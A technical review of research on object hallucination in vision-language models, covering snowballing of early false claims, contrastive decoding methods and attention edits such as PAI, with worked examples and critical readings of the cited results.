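Some attention heads copy a false number from the user's prompt. A model also reads its own earlier words as input, so once a caption mentions a dining table, that mention influences every later word, whether or not the photograph shows a table. An early false statement may then make later ones more likely, an effect called snowballing.

### One caption, word by word

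The probability of the next token $y_t$ depends on the image $v$, the prompt $x$ and all the text so far:

$$p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}).$$

Nothing in this expression marks which of the earlier words were true.

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with an oven, a fridge, a row of cupboards and an empty floor. The model might begin with "A kitchen with an oven and a fridge" or, wrongly, with "A kitchen with an oven and a dining table". Either way, the next sentence starts "There are also some", and the only plausible next words are "cupboards" and "chairs". After the accurate opening, "cupboards" has a logit of 3 and "chairs" a logit of 1, so the probability of "chairs" is 12 per cent. After the false opening, the image still favours "cupboards" by 2 logits, but if the mention of a table adds 3 to the logit of "chairs", its probability rises to 73 per cent and greedy decoding picks it.

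The caption might then continue with "One of them has a", and every possible ending would be false because there are no chairs. So an invented object can raise the scores of objects that usually appear with it, and it can also lead to sentences that have no true ending. A real table would raise the score of "chairs" just as much, but real tables usually have chairs around them.

A model may describe a table and chairs that aren't in the image because it expects both in any kitchen. In that case, it would have invented the chairs even if it hadn't mentioned the table. Evidence for snowballing has to show that the model would not have made the second mistake without the first.

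### Text-only models that reject their own claims

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) looked for such evidence in ChatGPT and GPT-4, using questions without images. They wrote 500 questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95 per cent of the time, before showing any reasoning. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

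ChatGPT got 40 per cent of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17 per cent. The researchers took the false claim from each wrong explanation and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. The models could therefore often recognise these claims as false, and apparently made them because they fit the wrong answers already given.

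These percentages may be somewhat high. The claims were false, so the right answer to nearly every check was "no", and a model that tended to answer "no" would have seemed to recognise its mistakes. Checking some true claims as well would have shown how much this tendency affected the percentages.

When the prompt added "Let's think step by step", the models' error rates were zero on the senator questions, at most 10 per cent on primes and at most 30 per cent on flights. Many of the errors therefore came from having to answer before working through the problem. The comparison with image description is loose because a caption doesn't start with an answer to a question. Zhang, Press and colleagues expected snowballing in open-ended text too, but did not test it.

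### A false description earlier in the conversation

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to images in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*. In a small trial, they had three models describe pictures, then asked each model about something it had described wrongly. Among questions that the models could answer correctly without the earlier description, more than 59 per cent of the answers repeated the mistake.

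For a larger test, MMHalSnowball, they started from questions about photographs with known answers. ChatGPT wrote a false answer to each question and a detailed description of the picture that supported it. The researchers placed this description in the conversation as if the tested model had written it, then asked the original question with the image still available. They built 4,973 of these conversations and tested 16 versions of vision-language models. As controls, they replaced the false description with a true one, or with a question and answer that had nothing to do with the picture. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models:

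| Model | Question alone | After a false description | After a true description | After an unrelated exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 15.0 | 89.3 | 65.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.1 | 14.7 | 90.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 20.0 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 2.6 | 93.2 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4V | 60.5 | 52.0 | not tested | not tested |

Every open model lost at least 31 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the description's false answer to 78 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly when they were asked alone. GPT-4V did so for only 23 per cent, and some of its replies corrected the description. It also refused about 12 per cent of the questions when they were asked alone, which lowered its starting score and makes its loss look smaller.

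The true description is the most useful control. It should draw about as much attention away from the image as the false one, yet accuracy rose, so reduced attention to the image cannot explain the collapse in accuracy. The models took the answer from the text, whether it was right or wrong.

But the benchmark tests something narrower than the kitchen example. Its questions are about what the description got wrong, so a model that fails has repeated a false claim and need not have invented anything new. The description is also unusually misleading because ChatGPT rewrote all of it to agree with the false answer, whereas a caption with one invented dining table would still describe the rest of the kitchen correctly.

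The remedy, Residual Visual Decoding, runs the model a second time with the image and the current question but without the earlier conversation $h$, and mixes the two sets of logits:

$$z = \alpha\, z(v, x) + (1-\alpha)\, z(v, h, x), \qquad \alpha = \min(2\tau, 1).$$

Here $\tau$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions for the question with and without the image. When the answer depends on the image, $\tau$ is high and the method gives the earlier conversation less weight. With this method, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy after a false description rose from 15.0 to 32.8 per cent, still less than half its score on the question alone. The model could still recall a six-digit number from earlier in the conversation 91.5 per cent of the time, down from 92.8.

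The method partly ignores the earlier conversation by running the model both with and without it. Both runs include the words already written in the current answer, so they are identical when there is no earlier conversation, and the method can't help with a single caption.

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 4,992 six-turn conversations. Accuracy collapsed after a misleading premise in the third turn and stayed low until the sixth, when the user told the model to look closely at the image again and accuracy recovered considerably. The amount of text alone can't have caused the collapse, because the conversation is longest in the sixth turn. The researchers conclude that the false history suppresses the visual evidence without erasing it. The recovery would also be expected if the model were deferring to the user, who first misleads it and later hints that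 something is wrong.

### Snowballing inside a single caption

Captions are a better test of whether a model's own mistakes spread, because no user can mislead it halfway through. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Far and Clearly*, tried to count how often this happens. They took 500 random samples from the data used for CHAIR and gave GPT-4o the correct description of each image along with the model's text. GPT-4o checked the text sentence by sentence, noted the first hallucination, and classed each later one as snowballed if it followed logically from the first and as independent if it didn't. For example, if a caption mentions a bridge that isn't in the image and then its handrails, the handrails are snowballed. The researchers report a high proportion of snowballed hallucinations, especially in video descriptions.

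The judge decided whether one statement follows from another, not whether one caused the other. In the kitchen example, it would probably call the chairs snowballed even if the model would have invented them without the table. GPT-4o also relied on written descriptions, so some of the "hallucinations" may have been real objects that the descriptions left out.

The results of FarSight, the team's remedy, don't fit their account well. FarSight changes how the model distributes its attention, to keep it from relying on tokens with little content. If it mainly stopped snowballing, the share of object mentions that were invented should fall, while the share of captions with at least one invented object should barely change, because the first mistake would remain. But with LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions fell from 48.0 to 41.6 per cent, about an eighth, while the share of mentions fell only from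 13.9 to 13.2 per cent, about a twentieth. FarSight seems to have reduced first mistakes more than later ones.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, tested more directly whether one invented object makes the next more likely, by correcting an early sentence and checking the ones that followed. They sampled five candidates for a sentence, used an object detector to check which of the named objects were in the picture, and kept a candidate with no invented objects. When they did this only for the second sentence, later sentences had fewer invented objects and more real ones than under greedy decoding. Correcting only the third sentence had a similar effect. Applying the method to every sentence lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with an invented object from 52.7 to 33.5 per cent.

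This is the best evidence so far that early mistakes in a caption encourage later ones. However, the new second sentence doesn't differ from the old one only in lacking the false object. It may also mention other real objects or be shorter, and the researchers don't report holding length fixed. Replacing the second sentence with a randomly chosen candidate would show how much rewriting alone changes the rest of the caption.

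The same team also trained the model to prefer accurate sentences to hallucinated ones. Training only on the first hallucination in each caption reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 52.7 to 5.3 per cent, and adding examples from later in the captions reduced it only to 4.3. This fits the idea that the first mistake matters most. But training on first mistakes may also have taught the model to avoid invented objects in general, which would produce the same result.

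### Long chains of visual reasoning

Reasoning models have more opportunities to build on a mistake, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. *HopChain* (2026) describes long answers in which the reasoning after one wrong intermediate step was coherent but based on false evidence. Perception errors were the most common kind in that study, and *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* likewise attributes 55 per cent of errors to perception and 33 per cent to logic.

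About a third of these perception errors disappeared when the researchers stopped the reasoning early and asked for an answer. In those cases, something in the later steps led the model to a wrong answer. The cause could be a new mistake that spread, or fading attention to the image, which is the researchers' explanation. Editing one false step and letting the model continue would help to separate the two.

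*Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (2025) reports a snowball effect in videos, in which an early mistake leads to more mistakes because the model processes frames in order. Noise in the first 10 per cent of frames had by far the largest effect on later hallucinations about behaviour, at 76.7 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the middle frames and close to zero for the last ones. These figures can't be shares of one total, since the first two add up to more than 100. The experiment damaged the input but did not alter the model's own text, so the result may only mean that the model relies heavily on the opening frames.

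### Other reasons for late mistakes

If mistakes snowball, they should become more common later in a caption, and they do, except at the very end. Peng and colleagues found that both real and invented objects become rarer in about the last tenth of a caption, where models often describe the mood of the scene instead.

Falling attention to the image would produce the same rise, and so would the model running out of objects it recognises, as Zheng and colleagues suggest. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (Han, Cho and Hong, 2026) cuts each caption at the first sentence, after the opening one, whose probability the image barely raises. With LLaVA-1.5, this reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 21.9 to 10.9 per cent. Removing late sentences would help under all three explanations, so we can't identify the cause from the success of remedies that shorten captions.

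Other results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that many invented objects don't depend on earlier mistakes. They gave models five different prompts for each image. Objects that appeared in only one of the five answers made up about 30 per cent of the invented objects. If most invented objects came from chance slips earlier in the text, they should vary more between answers. However, the total counts an object once for every answer it appears in, which gives recurring objects more weight. Among distinct invented objects, between about 46 and 68 per cent must have appeared only once, so earlier mistakes could still account for many of them.

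*First Logit Boosting* (2026) reports that the probability of hallucinated nouns in LLaVA-1.5's captions rose only slightly with position in sentences beginning with "The", but sharply in other sentences. The researchers suggest that "The" makes the model refer back to objects it has already described. If so, late sentences are risky largely because they name new objects, which is consistent with the model having run out of obvious ones. Snowballing would predict that sentences that refer back are at least as risky, since they build directly on the earlier text. But most objects named early in a caption are real, so referring back is usually safe.

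When Peng and colleagues replaced an invented object with a real one early in a description, the later sentences improved. If models invented objects only because they ran out of real ones to mention, the later sentences should have got worse, because the correction used up an object the model could have mentioned later. Running out of real objects and the influence of earlier inventions may well both play a part, but none of these studies measures how much each contributes.

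### A test with a fixed length and an edited prefix

To separate the three explanations, a researcher could take the accurate start of a kitchen caption and write three versions of the next clause, all with the same number of tokens. One adds a dining table that isn't in the image, another adds the cupboards that are, and the third is filler that names no object. The model then continues each caption for a fixed number of tokens, and the researcher counts the invented objects in each continuation, counting those that usually appear with dining tables separately from the rest.

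If snowballing is real, the false table should lead to more invented chairs than the filler, but not to more unrelated invented objects. If only falling attention matters, all three versions should give the same result because they are equally long. If the model is running out of real objects to mention, the clause about cupboards should lead to more inventions than the filler because it uses up a real object, while the false table should make no difference. A fourth version with an unlikely object, such as a surfboard, would show whether any false statement makes the model less accurate, or only one about an object strongly associated with others.

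None of the studies above ran this test, though several ran similar ones. Chen and colleagues replaced earlier sentences with filler of similar length, but they measured how hallucination detectors responded, not what the model wrote next. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) edited the text and measured what the model wrote next. They chose 120 images for which LLaVA-1.5-7B's first sentence contained no invented object. After that sentence, they inserted either neutral filler or a passage full of colours and adjectives. Neither insertion named a new object. They compared continuations of equal length.

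After the neutral filler, 20.0 per cent of the continuations contained an invented object, compared with 31.7 per cent after the colourful passage. But the model also named more objects after the colourful passage, 195 instead of 135. The share of those objects that were invented was almost the same, at 23.7 per cent after the filler and 24.1 per cent after the colourful passage. Earlier text can therefore increase the number of hallucinations by making the model name more objects, without making each one more likely to be invented.

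In a second experiment, the same team used four remedies for hallucination to generate caption openings, then let the unmodified model continue from them. Its hallucination rate was 21.3 per cent after its own opening and between 22.5 and 23.3 per cent after the others. Two of the four remedies clearly reduced hallucination in complete descriptions on AMBER. If their openings also contained fewer invented objects, snowballing should have led to a lower rate after them, but the rate was slightly higher. However, the differences are only one or two points, and the openings differed in many ways besides their mistakes.

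## Does contrastive decoding remove the language prior?

If a language prior leads a model to write "microwave" when describing a kitchen that has none, the word should stay likely even when the picture is too degraded to make out. Contrastive decoding is a family of remedies based on this idea. At each step the model runs twice, once normally and once on a degraded input, and the method subtracts the second run's scores from the first's. One such method, NoLan, leaves the image out of the second run. The subtraction can work for the stated reason only if the degraded run favours invented objects over real ones, so the method also tests the language-prior account.

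### Subtracting a second run

The technique comes from text-only models, where it compared a strong model with a weaker one, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods. In vision-language models, the weaker model is usually the same model with a worse input:

$$z_{\text{cd}} = (1+\alpha)\,z(\text{image}) - \alpha\,z(\text{degraded input}) = z(\text{image}) + \alpha d.$$

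Here $d$ is the difference between a word's logits in the two runs, and $\alpha$ is usually 1. Take a photograph of a counter with a kettle and no microwave, and a caption that has reached "On the counter there is a":

| | Logit with the image | Logit with the degraded input | After contrast, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| microwave | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The prior makes "microwave" likely in both runs, so the subtraction lowers it relative to "kettle", whose probability rises from 27 to 62 per cent. But as with NoLan, the subtraction also amplifies misleading visual evidence, for instance if a bread bin looks like a microwave. Contrastive decoding helps only when $d$ is larger for the real object than for the invented one.

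Subtraction can also promote nonsense. If "toboggan" has a logit of −2 with the image and −10 without it, contrast raises it to 6, level with "kettle". Most methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, which keeps a word $w$ only if the normal run gives it a large enough probability compared with the top word:

$$p(w) \ge \beta \max_{w'} p(w').$$

With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, a word must be within 2.3 logits of the top one, so "toboggan", which is 7 below, is excluded. The constraint has no connection to hallucination, but it makes random sampling behave more like greedy decoding by removing unlikely words.

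The variants differ in how they degrade the second run. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and adds a misleading instruction, such as one telling the model that it is a "confused object detector". Self-introspective decoding (SID) leaves both inputs unchanged but ranks the image tokens by attention in an early layer and passes on only the least attended, 100 of 576 for LLaVA-1.5 in one set-up. AvisC keeps only image tokens that draw unusually high attention, which probably include attention sinks. M3ID removes the image. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes HALC as contrasting different crops of the image.

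### A shift towards "yes"

In the paper that introduced VCD, *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on one set of adversarial POPE questions from 75.1 to 76.1 per cent, but hallucination got worse. Recall rose from 79.2 to 88.8 per cent while precision fell from 73.2 to 70.8, which implies that the model answered yes for about 37 per cent of the absent objects, up from 29. Accuracy improved because the model missed fewer of the objects that were in the image.

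Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found the same one-way shift towards "yes" in LLaVA-1.5-7B under greedy decoding. On random COCO questions, where half the correct answers are "yes", the model said "yes" 39.2 per cent of the time. VCD raised this to 46.4 per cent, and accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. On adversarial questions from GQA, another image collection, the model already said "yes" too often, at 54.0 per cent. VCD raised this to 63.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

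Given only the noisy COCO images, the model said "yes" 28.2 per cent of the time, so subtracting that run shifts answers towards "yes". This fits poorly with the language-prior account, which expects a model to accept plausible objects more readily when it sees the image poorly. Yin and colleagues argue that noise simply hides things. When asked how many uncut fruits were in one picture, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered four, and as noise increased it answered three, two and then none. VCD did not correct the original answer.

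They also built two fake remedies that deliberately bias the model towards "yes". One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the random COCO questions, the second reached 89.6 per cent, a percentage point more than VCD.

Their other explanation is the plausibility constraint, which removes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. In one example, the correct answer was "no", and LLaVA-1.5 gave it a probability of 91.2 per cent and "yes" 8.8 per cent. Sampling would get this wrong about once in eleven tries, but the constraint removes "yes", so the model always answers correctly. On random COCO questions, sampling scored 83.6 per cent and the constraint alone 85.4. ICD also scored 85.4, with the same share of "yes" answers, so its contrast seems to have added nothing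 there.

VCD scored 87.8, however, so the constraint accounts for less than half of its gain over sampling. That doesn't support Yin and colleagues' claim that the constraint explains nearly all the gains from contrastive decoding. The rest of VCD's gain came with a rise in "yes" answers from 39.8 to 46.4 per cent, which fits their first explanation.

### The same push for right and wrong answers

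A general push towards "yes" could still reduce hallucination if it were much weaker for absent objects and the method then corrected for the average push. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this difference in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images, using greedy decoding. The model correctly answered "yes" 3,453 times and hallucinated about 260 times.

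For each of these answers, they subtracted the "no" logit from the "yes" logit in both runs. The difference between the two results is how much contrastive decoding pushes the answer towards "yes" when $\alpha$ is 1. The AUC (also called AUROC) in the table measures how well a weaker push identifies the hallucinated answers.

| Method | AUC | Average push, hallucinated "yes" | Average push, correct "yes" | Hallucinated answers pushed further towards "yes" |
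|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

The median lead of "yes" over "no" was 3.16 logits before any contrast was applied. VCD therefore roughly doubled a typical lead, whether the answer was right or wrong. Its AUC was indistinguishable from chance. ICD pushed hallucinated answers in the right direction, but by far too little to change most of them.

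The model contained the information that a selective correction needs. From layer 8 onwards, linear probes could detect whether the object was present. Probes on the degraded runs also did well, with an AUC of 0.78 for VCD and 0.94 for ICD, and Bendre and colleagues infer that the signal is in both runs and mostly cancels in the subtraction. This explanation is convincing for ICD, which leaves the image intact, but less so for VCD, where the noise clearly weakened the signal and some of the difference should survive. Perhaps the information the probes detected had little influence on the "yes" and "no" logits.

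The null result for VCD doesn't seem to be due to an insensitive test. The same test gave an AUC of 0.885 for an artificial push built from the probe's own estimates. It would also have detected a selective component of only 0.15 logits added to VCD's push, which averaged 3.64 in size.

They then replaced the contrast with one constant, added to the margin on every question. The best constant, 0.84, gave 86.86 per cent accuracy, against 85.49 for plain greedy decoding, 85.04 for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89 for SID. The researchers chose it using the correct answers, which the three methods didn't use. But replacing VCD's separate push on each question with the average push, which needs no correct answers, also raised its accuracy, from 85.04 to 86.48 per cent. A constant contains no information about the picture. It raises accuracy because LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" too rarely on these questions,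 but it also adds false "yes" answers.

Bendre and colleagues conclude that the contrast is unrelated to hallucination, but this conclusion is better supported for VCD than for SID. SID's push was a sizeable 1.5 logits weaker for hallucinated answers. They call the relationship too weak to matter because hallucination explains under 3 per cent of the variation in the push. But only 7 per cent of the "yes" answers were hallucinated, and with a group that small, an AUC of 0.69 implies only about 3 per cent if the pushes are roughly normally distributed. SID's contrast therefore seems to contain some information about absent objects, although replacing it with its average still gave better accuracy. The layer-by-layer analysis covers only one model and one benchmark.

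### Captions, greedy decoding and random noise

Captions don't have a "yes" to favour, so they are a better test of whether contrast removes invented objects. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO images and measured the share of captions that mention an absent object:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
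| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

VCD and SID were run with the same constraint as the fourth row, so comparing them with that row shows the effect of the contrast alone. The contrast made the captions worse in five of the six cases. In the sixth, SID on LLaVA-1.5, it raised the score by 1.6 points.

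Comparing a contrastive method that uses sampling against greedy decoding is slightly unfair to the contrastive method, because the two also differ in randomness. Yin and colleagues removed that difference by using greedy decoding throughout. In their set-up, 21.6 per cent of captions contained an invented object without contrastive decoding, compared with 25.4 per cent with VCD and 24.9 per cent with SID.

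Even *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), the paper that proposed SID, found greedy decoding hard to beat. On random POPE questions with LLaVA-1.5, greedy decoding scored 88.8 per cent and VCD scored at most 87.0.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar average and spread, and kept the constraint. With LLaVA-1.5, 51.4 per cent of captions then had an invented object, compared with 57.2 per cent for VCD. For SID the figures were almost equal, at 51.5 per cent with noise and 51.8 per cent with the real contrast. The noise that replaced VCD's contrast had a standard deviation of only 0.38 logits, so it changed the constrained sampler very little. VCD's contrast therefore did more harm than a small random disturbance, but this is not evidence that noise cures hallucination.

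The last piece of evidence from Bendre and colleagues is weaker. Among object words in LLaVA-1.5's captions, VCD had raised the logits of 66.5 per cent of the invented ones and 61.1 per cent of the real ones. But a word is more likely to reach the caption if the contrast raised it, so this sample is biased towards raised words. Among the top ten candidates at every step, chosen or not, VCD raised about half of each kind. SID raised 58.7 per cent of real objects and lowered 61.2 per cent of invented ones in LLaVA-1.5, which is the intended pattern. In the two newer models it raised most of both, which Bendre and colleagues count as a failure. But raising both can still help if real objects rise more than invented ones, and on average they rose 0.3 to 0.7 logits more in all three models.

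### Contrasts that favour the right object

*CONCOR* measures this difference directly. Chen and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from 2,000 COCO images, each with one object that is in the picture and four that are not. Some of the absent objects often appear in such scenes. For one picture with a backpack, the wrong options were a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink. The researchers recorded each option's logits in both runs, before any constraint, and calculated

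$$\text{CGM} = d_{\text{present}} - \text{average of } d_{\text{absent}}.$$

A positive value, which they call the contrastive grounding margin, means that the contrast favours the real object. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B vary widely:

| Method | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy, $\alpha = 1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
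| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD fails here as it did in the POPE tests, and a stronger contrast makes it worse. ICD and AvisC nearly always favour the real object, and a stronger contrast helps them. SID makes large corrections in both directions. It fixed 288 wrong answers and spoiled 81 right ones, so tripling its strength lowered accuracy. The ranking of the four methods by average margin stayed the same on pictures from two other collections, and when a tenth or a fifth of COCO's labels were deleted to imitate missing annotations. The ranking did change for some models. With both sizes of InstructBLIP, ICD's margin was negative and its accuracy fell below the baseline.

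These results are evidence that contrastive decoding can provide useful signal. But the model sampled its answers, so contrastive decoding could have raised accuracy just by making the top-ranked answer more likely, without changing any rankings. Repeating the test with greedy decoding would show how often the top-ranked answer changes.

The multiple-choice results also don't carry over to captions. On AMBER, 46.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained a hallucination without contrastive decoding. VCD left this figure unchanged, ICD lowered it to 40.2 and SID to 39.0, but AvisC, the best method on the multiple-choice questions, raised it to 48.0. Chen and colleagues attribute AvisC's result to the way it opens captions. When they tested openings from the four methods, AvisC's led to the most hallucinations later in the caption. Another possibility is that choosing among five named objects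 is much easier than deciding what to mention.

### Applying contrast only at risky moments

Contrast at every step can damage captions that were fine without it. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a small classifier to predict from attention patterns when the model is about to mention an invented object, and applied contrast only then. The paper tested the classifier with five contrastive methods on two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. With VCD on Qwen3-VL, the share of COCO captions that mention an absent object fell from 35.4 to 31.8 per cent. In most settings, the classifier undid the damage in about 60 per cent of the captions that constant contrast had made worse, but it also lost some of the improvements.

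The classifier switched the contrast on at about 70 per cent of steps, so Hu and colleagues tested whether using less contrast was enough to reduce invented objects. On 100 images, averaged over the five methods, 36.4 per cent of captions contained an invented object when the contrast was always on. The rate was 36.9 per cent when the contrast was on at a random 70 per cent of steps and 32.4 per cent when the classifier chose the steps, so the timing matters.

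It is less clear what the classifier learned. For training, the researchers labelled the text leading up to each object as normal or hallucinated, and discarded real objects mentioned after the first invented one. The normal examples therefore come from earlier in each caption than the hallucinated ones, so the classifier could do well by recognising late positions. Switching the contrast on after a fixed number of words would test this. The gains over ordinary beam search are also small. On Qwen3-VL, beam search gave 30.8 per cent and the five combinations gave 29.0 to 31.8 per cent. The main results don't include greedy decoding.

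### Contrast against two degraded runs

Late in a caption, removing the image changes the model's predictions less, so contrastive decoding has a weaker signal where hallucinations are most common. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, measured how much the image raised the log-probability of each word. The average increase fell from 0.39 in the first half of LLaVA-1.5's captions to 0.07 in the second. They also used this increase to predict which words were hallucinated on 50 images, but it reached an AUROC of only 0.588. They report that it beat two simple measures of the model's uncertainty, which scored 0.380 and 0.401. However, both measures would have beaten it, with scores of about 0.6, if their predictions had been reversed.

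*CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the contrast strong with two degraded runs. One keeps only the least attended image tokens, as SID does. The other removes the whole image and also the most attended words in the prompt and the caption so far. The weight on the second run grows as the caption gets longer.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 57.0 per cent under sampling to 39.5, while the share of real objects mentioned rose slightly, from 75.0 to 76.3. In the same test, M3ID lowered the share of captions with an invented object to 47.1 per cent and SID lowered it to 48.9. Beam search lowered it to 50.7, so removing randomness cannot explain the whole gain. The POPE result is less impressive. Anand and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 81.7 to 83.9 per cent, but Bendre and colleagues got 85.5 from the 7-billion-parameter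 model with greedy decoding alone.

The language-prior account doesn't explain well why the second run helps. Subtracting a run that lacks the image and the most important words amplifies the influence of both. If "oven" and "fridge" earlier in a caption make "microwave" more likely, this contrast should strengthen their effect and produce more invented microwaves. Yet in a test with a single degraded run, removing the image alone gave 45.4 per cent, and removing the important words as well lowered this to 43.2. Removing random words instead raised it to 50.7. The choice of words matters, but the improvement can't come simply from subtracting what the earlier text leads the model to expect.

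## Does changing attention to the image reduce hallucination?

Contrastive decoding corrects the scores at the end of each step, after the model has processed the image and the text. Other methods act earlier, by changing how much the language model attends to the image while it writes. They often reduce the number of invented objects in captions, sometimes by half, but they also make models leave out real objects, and they help less with other kinds of questions. It is harder to show whether they work because models otherwise attend too little to the image.

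### Raising the scores of image tokens

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) introduced PAI, a method that later studies often use as a baseline, in *Paying More Attention to Image*. They took captions in which a model had invented an object, removed the image, and had the model continue from only the prompt and the text before that object. In a substantial share of cases, the same object appeared within the next ten tokens. They call this "text inertia" and attribute it to neglect of the image. However, they did not report the same test for objects that were in the image, and text that mentions an oven and a fridge would lead a model to "sink" whether or not the kitchen has one.

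PAI acts on the attention scores before the softmax. Let $s_j$ be the score that a head gives token $j$ when the model is about to choose the next word. For every image token, PAI replaces it with

$$s'_j = s_j + \alpha\,|s_j|.$$

The scores of text tokens stay the same, but the weights must still add up to 1, so any weight the image tokens gain comes from the text tokens. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.6 for Shikra and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens.

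Suppose a head can attend to just four tokens, with $\alpha = 0.5$:

| Token | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the input | 4 | 76% | 4 | 63% |
| The word "counter" | 2 | 10% | 2 | 9% |
| Patch showing a kettle | 2 | 10% | 3 | 23% |
| Patch showing bare wall | 1 | 4% | 1.5 | 5% |

The image's share of attention doubles from 14 to 28 per cent. The two text tokens each lose a sixth of their weight, but most of the image's gain comes from the first token, an attention sink. PAI therefore skips the early layers, where the sink has not yet formed. The choice of layers matters for some models, including Shikra, which invented an object in 37.2 per cent of captions with PAI in the later layers only. With PAI in every layer, the figure was 56.4 per cent, about the same as without PAI.

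In the example, PAI also sharpens the head's focus, raising the kettle patch's weight from 2.7 to 4.5 times that of the wall patch. But this happens only when the scores are positive. If the two patches had scores of −1 and −2, PAI would raise them to −0.5 and −1, and the ratio would shrink from 2.7 to 1.6. Liu and colleagues apply PAI to all heads because, they argue, heads with low attention to the image get a smaller increase. The absolute value in the formula undermines this argument, since a score of −4 rises by as much as a score of 4.

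PAI also runs the model without the image and subtracts a tenth of the resulting scores. This is NoLan's correction with a strength of 0.1, and it seems to do little for LLaVA-1.5. With this correction on and the attention edit almost off ($\alpha = 0.1$), 47.4 per cent of captions contained an invented object, compared with 46.2 per cent for the unmodified model. The attention edit therefore accounts for most of PAI's gain.

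### Fewer invented objects, and fewer real ones

With greedy decoding, PAI cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mention an absent object from 46.6 to 24.8 per cent. MiniGPT-4's share fell from 32.8 to 26.3 per cent and Shikra's from 51.2 to 37.6.

Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) retested PAI on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* and found a smaller drop in the share of captions with an invented object, from 47.9 to 30.1 per cent. The captions also mentioned fewer of the real objects, 70.8 per cent instead of 78.1. Together with the paper's precision figures, this implies that PAI removed roughly 45 per cent of the invented objects and 9 per cent of the real ones. So the edit is selective, but part of the improvement comes from naming fewer objects. Most of the benefit appeared in long captions. When captions were limited to 64 tokens, the share with an invented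 object fell only from 21.3 to 19.2 per cent.

Some of PAI's sample captions also repeat themselves. One describes a park bench twice, in almost the same words, as being in the middle of the scene with trees and bushes behind it. Repeating a real object lowers CHAIR's per-mention score without making the caption more accurate, and it leaves less of the caption in which the model could mention objects that aren't in the image.

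On yes/no questions the results vary. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Jo, Bae and Kim, 2026) reports that PAI barely changed LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy, from 84.8 to 84.9 per cent, but more than halved the share of captions with invented objects. Song and colleagues found a rise in accuracy from 84.7 to 87.1 per cent. PAI changes only the attention of the token that is about to predict a word. A yes/no answer involves one such step, and by then the prompt tokens already contain much of the image information the model uses to answer.

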